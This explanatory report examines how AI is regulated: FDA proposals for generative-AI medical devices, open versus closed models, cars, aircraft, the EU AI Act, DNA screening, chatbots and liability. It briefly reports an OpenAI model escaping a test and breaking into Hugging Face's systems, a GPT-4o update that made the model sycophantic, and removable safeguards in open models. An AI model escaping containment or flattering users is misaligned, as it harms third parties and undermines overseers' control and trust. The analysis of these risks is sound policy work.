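| Reliability | Consistent answers, and equal performance for different groups | Changing the advice when a patient rewords the question |
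| Independent action | Planning, noticing errors in other software, stopping for human approval | Taking an irreversible step without asking anyone |

A medical device can also fail by being too cautious. One that sends everyone to the emergency department would miss no heart attacks, but it would waste patients' time and fill the hospital.

The second stage is to confirm that the device works in realistic clinical conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in rising order of rigour. A company could test the device on past patients' records, or run it in a hospital without showing doctors its output. It could have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's answers in real cases, or follow patients in a prospective study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence. Where there is no single right answer, the company might compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians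 or with a typical clinician. Another language model could do the grading if it were qualified and independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

After sale, the manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for this monitoring. Innolitics, which sells the engineering work that such monitoring would require, strongly favours this exchange, arguing that pre-sale studies can bankrupt a company and measure only one version of a model.

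Replacing some testing before release with monitoring afterward puts early patients at risk. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in one conversation out of 2,000. A test with 500 conversations has only a 22% chance of including the error. If the device then has 100,000 conversations a month and clinicians review 1% of them, they have about a 95% chance of seeing the error within six months. By then, it will have occurred in about 300 conversations. Monitoring can find faults too rare for any affordable study to catch, but it is a poor substitute for a study when the fault is common enough for a study to find.

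Lenz (2026), a medical device expert, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them. The monitoring may also require new legal powers.

### What the responses have said

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but calls for tests of specific tasks instead of claims about general "competency". A model with broad medical knowledge might still perform poorly at the task its manufacturer sells it for. The Chamber also wants clear criteria for when information becomes firm advice. It warns that without them, companies could rate similar devices differently or design products to fall just below a boundary.

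Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening". She also thinks hospitals should vet the tools they buy. A large teaching hospital can do this much more easily than a small clinic.

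Lenz raises the more basic objection that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do under design controls. Those steps check a device against written requirements, but the FDA has not explained how to write requirements for a product whose outputs vary so much.

Binding rules may be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington also notes that the FDA has not said how its new risk ratings fit the three existing device classes. AI guidance is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

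### One diagnostic assistant, built twice

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that reads an emergency patient's notes and test results and suggests possible diagnoses to the doctor. The company could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, or use a closed model through another company's API. In both cases, the FDA would expect it to prove the safety of the finished assistant, not of the model alone. But the two versions would give the manufacturer different amounts of control:

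| | Open-weight model | Hosted closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Stays the same until the manufacturer changes it | The developer can change or retire it, within the contract |
| Testing | Unlimited, and can include the model's internals | Mostly limited to answers, under the developer's terms of use |
| Training data | Often poorly documented, unless the model is strictly open source | Usually secret |
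| Repairs | The manufacturer has to make or install them | The developer may make them, but they can alter the device |
| Who answers to the FDA | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |

Keeping the same version of the model matters most, because test results apply only to the version the manufacturer tested. With an open-weight model, the manufacturer can keep the files and compare digital fingerprints to prove that a hospital is running the same ones. It also has to keep the surrounding software and settings unchanged, because they can affect the model's answers.

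Developers of closed models often let customers choose a dated version, but eventually retire old versions. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes. In 2024 it asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. A nightly test would probably reveal a large drop in accuracy, but could miss a change that affects results only for a rare disease.

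A hosted service can also change while the weights stay the same. If the assistant had used Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters might have sent a doctor's question about an unusual infection to an older model that the manufacturer had never tested. The assistant would also have stopped working for more than two weeks during the June 2026 suspension.

Testing is easier with open weights too. The FDA wants manufacturers to try to manipulate their devices with hostile prompts, which a closed model's developer might mistake for misuse and block. A manufacturer with the weights can run as many of these tests as its resources allow, and can look for hidden behaviour in the model's activations.

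Open weights are less useful for finding out what a model was trained on. A high score on a medical exam means little if the model saw the questions during training, and without good documentation the manufacturer cannot rule this out for either the open or the proprietary version of the assistant. The manufacturer can reduce the problem by testing the model on new questions based on recent patients.

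The FDA has suggested that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file" with details such as the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and plans for announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file without seeing its confidential contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a maker of gel capsules telling the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. The file would not authorise the model for medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, and those that earn little from medical customers may not submit a file.

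Security flaws may be fixed sooner in a closed model, because its developer has specialists who may notice and fix a flaw before a small device maker has heard of it. A manufacturer that uses an open model has to watch for flaws itself, and may have to retrain the model and repeat its tests. But the developer's quick fix could also make the closed model worse at diagnosis. An update that made the model sycophantic, as one did to GPT-4o, would be dangerous in an assistant that should challenge a doctor's first guess.

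If a medical AI assistant misses a heart attack, the FDA will deal with its manufacturer, whether the model inside is open or closed. If the model is closed, the manufacturer may try to recover money from the model's developer, though contracts often limit such claims. Free open models usually come with a licence that disclaims all warranties, so a manufacturer that uses one is likely to bear the cost alone.

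For this product, an open-weight model is therefore easier to control, provided that the manufacturer has the staff to test and maintain the model. The advantage comes from holding a fixed copy, and a closed model's developer could offer much the same by contract, for instance by running an unchanging version on servers reserved for the manufacturer. The usual objection to open weights, that users can remove the safeguards, matters little here because the manufacturer wants the safeguards and would lose its business without them.

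### Cars

Carmakers have mainly used general-purpose models for conversation. When Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its voice assistant in 2024, it said ChatGPT would have no access to the vehicle's data. Developers are now applying similar models to driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo model takes in video and reasons in words about what a car should do. Nvidia published the model's weights in January 2026 so that other companies could adapt it.

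The United States has no federal standard for how well driving software must drive. The federal government relies mainly on crash reports, which companies have had to file since 2021, and on its power to order recalls. States can require permits, as California does. In the European Union, a company that seeks approval for a fully automated vehicle has to show how it manages safety, let the authorities test the vehicle and report problems afterwards.

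The American system depends on noticing bad driving after it starts. In October 2025 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars that school year. In December Waymo issued a recall that updated the software in 3,067 vehicles. The district said violations continued after Waymo had started the updates.

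NHTSA could see what Waymo's cars did, so it did not need to know how Waymo had trained its software. It could also deal with the company itself, which was able to update every car in its fleet.

Open driving software can leave regulators without a manufacturer to hold responsible. In 2016 NHTSA asked a start-up, Comma.ai, for safety information about a $999 kit that would let ordinary cars steer themselves on motorways, and warned of penalties of up to $21,000 a day if it did not reply. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the kit and soon published its software for free. Comma.ai later sold hardware on which owners could install the software themselves. A regulator can still act against a company that sells the hardware, but it has much less power over a driver who downloads the code and builds the device at home.

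### Aircraft

Aviation has stricter rules, and general-purpose models fit them badly. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, expects engineers to trace requirements to the code that implements them. They cannot do this with a neural network, because no particular group of weights corresponds neatly to a requirement such as "recognise the runway".

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. Engineers can test the first kind as a fixed product, but test results for the second kind could become invalid as the system changes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first detailed proposal for certifying AI in November 2025, beginning with systems that assist people or work alongside them.

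A manufacturer could more easily use a language model to answer passengers' questions about the film selection than to advise the pilots. The first use would probably count as Level E and have no objectives to meet, but the second would subject the same model to far more demanding rules.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union already regulates medical devices, machinery, toys, lifts and many other products. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for some of the AI inside them. AI counts as high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if existing law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most diagnostic software falls into this category.

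The manufacturer of the diagnostic assistant would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and automatic logs, and design the assistant so that people can oversee it. It would also have to show that the assistant is accurate, robust and secure. It could combine the paperwork for these duties with its medical device paperwork, and the same outside body could assess both. These duties fall on the manufacturer even if another company trained the model, though the Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

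The Act applies to cars and aircraft indirectly. The European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws, so a carmaker does not have to follow two separate sets of rules.

The duties for AI inside regulated products were due to apply from August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but largely leaves standards bodies to work out how a company can demonstrate this. Without standards, manufacturers would have had to guess, and the outside bodies would have had little to check them against. Many countries had also been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules.

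The amendment is also meant to reduce duplication. Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act, but the Commission can limit duties that overlap with those in device law. Manufacturers had wanted a bigger change, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law that would move medical devices into the same indirect system as cars and aircraft. Machinery has already moved to that system. The Commission can now add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, so a maker of industrial robots should be able to find its safety duties in one law.

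These products remain regulated during the delay. Until August 2028, a European authority can use device law to take a dangerous diagnostic assistant off the market, but it cannot penalise the manufacturer for failing to meet the AI Act's additional requirements for data, logs and human oversight.

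## Which harms from AI involve no regulated product?

Drug-discovery software normally searches for molecules that treat disease and rejects those that would poison the patient. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, how somebody might misuse such software. To find out, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, used their own software to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

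Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022 but withheld the technical details. They had shown that the software could quickly list molecules it predicted to be toxic, but such predictions can be wrong, and they had not made or tested any of the molecules. To turn a toxic molecule into a weapon, somebody still has to make it, keep it stable and spread it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own factory, yet the sarin with which it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 was impure.

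No drug regulator would have seen Urbina and Ekins's work, because they never planned to give their molecules to anyone and so had nothing to submit.

Product rules miss several other kinds of harm, for different reasons:

| Harm | Why product rules miss it | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as designing a poison or faking sexual images | The person responsible may sell nothing | Weapons treaties, controls on materials, criminal law, the EU's new ban on "nudification" |
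| Bad medical or emotional advice from a general chatbot | The developer does not offer the chatbot as a medical product | Liability law and some state laws |
| Harm spread over many people, such as fraud | There is no product whose safety an inspector could test | Criminal law and duties on banks |
| Accidents during development | Nothing is on sale yet | Mainly lawsuits for negligence |

### Chemical weapons

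The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, covers even new molecules because it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons, and in an amount that suits that purpose. Member countries must make it a crime to develop or produce such weapons, so someone who designed a nerve agent with AI and began to make it would be breaking the law.

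The checks that might catch this person early are weaker because they rely on lists. Companies must declare certain work with listed chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of their factories. Many countries also require export licences for the ingredients of chemical weapons. A new molecule will not be on the lists, although some of its ingredients may be. The lists can also be slow to change. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and a Russian chemist revealed the programme in the 1990s. The Convention's members added these agents to the lists only in 2019, after an attempted murder with one of them in Salisbury, England.

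Another option is to control the software. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recommends waiting lists for risky tools, access through an API, more ethics training for computing students, and regulation of the software itself. Waiting lists and APIs work only if the developer keeps the tool on its own servers. The company's program resembled open-source software that was already available, so restricting that program would not have stopped someone else from trying the same thing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature when nobody had shown that the technology made weapons much easier to develop.

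### Orders for DNA

Biology has a more promising checkpoint in the companies that make DNA to order. Researchers who need a long stretch of DNA usually send the sequence to one of these companies, which can compare it with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls synthesis a critical point of control, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

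Screening of DNA orders was largely voluntary for decades. Hopkins (2026) recalls in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA to a Guardian journalist without properly vetting the order. Suppliers have had a weak incentive to be careful, because they pay for screening that benefits everyone, and a careless competitor can charge less. Screening now costs small firms less. *Closing the implementation gap* (2026) notes that IBBIS, a non-profit initiative, provides free, open-source screening software.

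On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, using a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

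The screening policy does not cover buyers who use private money. Federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to an estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to, and a terrorist would probably use private money. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Until one passes, a future president can revise the policy.

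Biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the policy in comments to Science, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its wording vague. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have enough money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that screening covers only some of the ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

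The European Union is still working on a common rule. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. In June 2026, national ministers agreed on a directive that accompanies the Act, but not on the Act itself (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026).

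AI could make screening less reliable, because a newly designed sequence may not closely resemble anything on a list of known dangers. Google DeepMind's prototype, SynthID Bio, watermarks proteins designed with AI. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests that this could give suppliers more confidence in the sequences they ship. But developers would have to adopt it, and someone running an open model might be able to leave the watermark out. Supporters of screening do not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80% of suppliers screening both their orders and their customers by 2030.

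### Chatbots that nobody sells as medical devices

Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges this intent largely by the company's claims. A company that sells a chatbot for treating depression is therefore subject to FDA regulation, while a general chatbot can discuss depression with anyone who brings it up. OpenAI said in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That month it launched ChatGPT Health, which can use people's medical records, and said that it did not intend the service for diagnosis or treatment.

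A boundary like this makes sense, because if every tool people consulted about their symptoms were a medical device, the FDA would have to regulate search engines. But the boundary also means a company can stay outside device law by making more modest claims, even if people use its chatbot exactly as they would an authorised one.

Lawsuits address some harms that product regulation does not cover. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. She argued, among other things, that the app was defectively designed and that its developer had failed to protect children. The defendants replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

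In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She held that the app could count as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue her claim that Google had supplied a component of the app, which could matter to developers of general-purpose models, whose customers build them into their own apps. But the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

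Some states have passed laws rather than wait for the courts. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Both laws regulate an application, as LeCun and Ng recommend. They are easy to apply to Character.AI, but if a teenager runs an open model on a home computer, there is no operator to comply with them.

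### Fake sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers putting such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

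The EU ban on AI nudification is easy to apply to an app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs. The ban also affects general image generators, because providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these safeguards. The developer of a hosted generator can use both. When people used xAI's Grok to undress women and children in photographs in January 2026, xAI was slow to respond, but it could restrict the feature on its own servers.

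Users can remove an open generator's safeguards, so it is unclear whether a regulator would consider them adequate. If it did, the ban would do little about the altered generators that offenders already prefer. If it didn't, the ban might prevent companies from lawfully publishing capable image generators in Europe, and a rule about one application would become a rule about releasing models.

The AI Act also generally exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for national criminal law. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish such images where this is likely to cause serious harm. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made publishing them a federal crime, and since May 2026 it has required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply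 whichever AI generator made the image, but the victim has to find the image before requesting its removal.

### Fraud

Fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses, so the law has no obvious gap, but it is hard to enforce. Criminals, often in another country, can use AI to write to thousands of people in fluent language or to imitate a relative's voice. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, though only some of that involved AI. Most victims could not find the thief to sue, and many lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, which is one of Shavell's reasons for having safety rules.

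A safety test of the model would not help much either, because a fraudulent email asking a colleague to pay an invoice can have the same wording as an honest one.

However, the thief usually has to move the money through a bank. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments.

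### Accidents before there is a product

A laboratory that trains a general-purpose model may have no particular product in mind, so rules such as design controls do not apply to it. When an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, it harmed another company even though no one had bought or used a product.

Criminal law is a poor fit for such accidents. The main American law against hacking generally applies to people who break into a computer knowingly or intentionally, and a laboratory whose model escapes may not have intended any break-in. The injured company could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the laboratory had not taken reasonable care. There are few established standards for testing AI agents, so the two sides could argue at length about what reasonable care means, even if the laboratory could pay for the damage.

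Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that these incidents have intensified the political debate in Europe over who should be responsible for harm that AI agents cause during testing, before a company has put them on the market.

### Europe's new liability rules

A new Product Liability Directive will give European victims of defective software stronger rights. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

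The Directive settles a long-standing dispute by counting software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the company's servers. A manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Because victims can rarely see how an AI system works, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely, the court can presume it.

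The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts it with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent only loses somebody's money. The Directive is therefore little help with fraud. It also does not cover most laboratory accidents, because it applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service.

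The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free program for managing diabetes would not be liable. If a company then built that program into an insulin pump, the company would be liable for defects in the whole pump, including the volunteer's code. Similarly, a patient injured by the diagnostic assistant described earlier could claim against its manufacturer whichever model was inside. If the model was closed, the patient might also be able to claim against the model's developer, as the maker of a defective component.

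It is less clear whether the exception protects a large company that publishes a model's weights, and courts will have to decide. Many open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not qualify as free and open-source software. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service may also be engaged in a commercial activity.

Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can count as the manufacturer of the new version. If an altered model injures someone, the original developer can argue that the defect did not exist when it released the model. The victim might reply that the original was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove, but nobody knows whether a court would agree. If it did not, the victim might have a claim only against an anonymous Hugging Face user, or no claim at all if that user was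 not acting commercially.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue companies at fault, including for some kinds of damage that product liability leaves out. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring such rules back. One Green member said "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", rejecting the idea that liability threatens innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

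### Should defences be downstream?

Most of these laws act on something other than the model, such as a DNA order, a bank transfer or an app. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most defences belong outside the model, because a model usually lacks the information it would need to detect misuse. They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into revealing a password. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish phishing from marketing, because the criminal can add the malicious link afterwards. But the email provider can examine the sender and the link, and the victim's browser can block the false website.

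Downstream defences also have the advantage that nobody can remove them by fine-tuning a model. They can also protect against dangers unrelated to AI. Gronvall, for instance, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as after an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plan for biological threats that combines the governance of AI models with downstream defences such as DNA screening, disease monitoring, tracing attacks to their source and emergency response.

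The argument is most convincing when an attacker needs something from an organisation that can refuse, as when a poisoner needs chemicals from a supplier or a thief needs a bank account. A hacker may need only a computer and an internet connection, so defence depends on every owner of a vulnerable machine. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to infect computers around the world, including many in England's National Health Service that had not received the fix. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. WannaCry's creators did not need AI, but AI could help attackers find such flaws and exploit them faster than hospitals can update their equipment.

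Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, somebody would still have to fix those computers. Restricting models cannot do that, and it cannot keep hacking skills scarce for long, as the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. A delay of a few months mainly helps organisations that can use the time to fix flaws. Microsoft or a large bank could probably fix many, but a small clinic that updates its computers once a year would probably not fix any.

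## Should AI development be regulated too, and what do current laws require?

A clinic that updates its computers once a year cannot fix software flaws as fast as a model that is good at finding them can uncover them. The model's developer could have measured that ability before release and given software companies time to prepare. Governments disagree about whether the law should require developers to do this or should target only people who misuse the models.

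### The case for regulating only uses

LeCun and Ng argue that a model, like an electric motor, is neither safe nor dangerous until someone puts it to use. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, applies the same reasoning to people in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). Everyone is capable of crime, but governments punish crimes instead of locking everyone up in advance. Stoica thinks tests before release will miss much of what matters, because testers would have to foresee every task, tool and setting. An agent that passes its tests in January may by June be using a tool that didn't exist when it was tested. He would keep such tests as a minimum and put most of the effort into independent checks on how AI systems behave in use.

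Rules for developers may also protect the companies that can best afford them. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $5 million per model. That adds half a percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but it doubles the cost of one that took $5 million. LeCun complained about this kind of regulatory capture in 2023, and Stoica similarly warns of burdens that favour established companies over start-ups and open-source developers.

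Companies that publish weights also cannot supervise the people who use them. Meta could hardly check what people did with 650 million downloads of Llama. If it were liable for all the resulting harm, its only safe choice would be to stop publishing. Ng adds in *Keep Open Source Free!* that AI, like electricity, has far more good uses than bad ones, so he thinks hindering a few bad actors does not justify slowing it down.

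### The case for acting before release

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, disagree with him about regulation. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), they and their colleagues wrote that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if a model shows worrying abilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before public release. He compared them to cars and aircraft, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed.

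People who want AI development regulated too think a few abilities are too dangerous to control only after release. Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and one successful attempt could kill millions. American law already treats anthrax this way by requiring laboratories to register before possessing the bacteria.

*Beyond the Binary* warns that published weights have "no undo button" and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. It also says that one company's caution achieves little without a common standard, because if one developer decides that a model is too dangerous to publish, a competitor can publish a similar one with hardly any testing.

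Finally, one step by the developer can sometimes replace separate safeguards by every company that uses the model. If the developer filters text about biological weapons out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, every copy of the model lacks that knowledge. To get the same result after training, every hosting company and app maker would have to block the same questions, and an attacker would need to find only one company that didn't.

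### How well the arguments hold up

Stoica's comparison with people is weak. The law restricts people in advance when an activity is dangerous enough, and two of his own examples, driving and practising medicine, require a licence. The police can also stop a criminal by arresting them, but thousands of people can run copies of the same model, and stopping one of them leaves the other copies running. A more serious problem is that somebody has to be able to observe an AI system to check its behaviour. This is possible for ChatGPT or Airbnb's customer service assistant, but not for a model on a private computer. The only tests that the developer of an open-weight model can be sure of carrying out are those before release.

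The claim that some abilities are dangerous in any use is much stronger for biology than for hacking. Defenders need to find software flaws too, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate a break-in when American models refused to help. In hacking, the danger depends largely on who gets the ability first, which is a reason to give defenders early access but not necessarily to withhold the model permanently. Software companies can use that time to patch the flaws, whereas nobody can immunize people against a new virus in a few weeks.

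California's Senate Bill 1047 does not fit the theory of regulatory capture very well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, although they could easily have afforded to comply. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. However, Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from a rule that competitors with open models could not meet.

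Open developers cannot answer for every user, so a law could require them to test their models' safety before release without making them liable for every later crime. OpenAI, for example, tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before publishing it, and Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until it had finished its safety evaluations. Tech Policy Press takes roughly this position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but arguing that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. However, a developer whose model fails to meet that standard has no lasting safeguard to add and may have to keep the model private.

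The biggest practical weakness of rules for developers is that a government can enforce them only against companies under its jurisdiction. In 2023 Ng worried that other countries would be left behind if regulation stifled open source, because so much of the talent was in the United States. By 2026 the leading open models came from China, so if the United States required a licence to publish model weights, it would mainly hold back American companies.

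### When the main laws apply

Neither the European Union nor any American state requires a licence to train a model. Most of their rules apply once a developer offers a model to other people, though some also cover what the developer did during training.

| Law or proposal | When it applies | Can an open-weight developer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Release in the EU | Yes, with less paperwork if the licence is free and open |
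| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Release in the EU, with some duties reaching back into training | Partly, because it cannot monitor or recall private copies |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before training begins, and again at release | Uncertain, because the duties extended to many altered copies |
| California's SB 53 | Training above a set size, release and internal use | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes |
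| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Before release, but voluntary | Yes |
| US export directive of 12 June 2026 | Use of two named models by foreigners | Not once the weights are public |
| China's draft export controls | Transfer of listed technology abroad | Probably, under simplified licensing |

### The European Union

The AI Act excludes models developed and used only for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, although testing in real-world conditions can still fall under the Act. A university or company can therefore train a model of any size, study it and delete it without having any obligations to the Commission. To this extent, European law is already consistent with LeCun's advice not to regulate research and development.

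The exclusion gives less freedom to a company that plans to sell its model, because it will later have to explain how it trained it. Design controls for medical devices work in a similar way. Since August 2025 the developer of a general-purpose model has had four basic duties:

1. It must keep technical documentation, including information on training and testing, for the authorities.
2. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
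3. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The reasoning is that anyone can then inspect the model directly. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, because people can't tell from the weights what data the developer used to train the model.

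Many models that people call open source don't qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence is not free and open if, for example, it restricts use to research or requires companies above a certain size to sign a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Amazon's Ergo would probably not qualify either, because large companies that offer it as a service need a separate agreement.

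The exemption also disappears if a model poses "systemic risk", which means roughly that it is among the most capable models and could do harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of calculations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model performs about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust its weights.

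Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This is almost four times the threshold, so the Act presumes that this version poses systemic risk.

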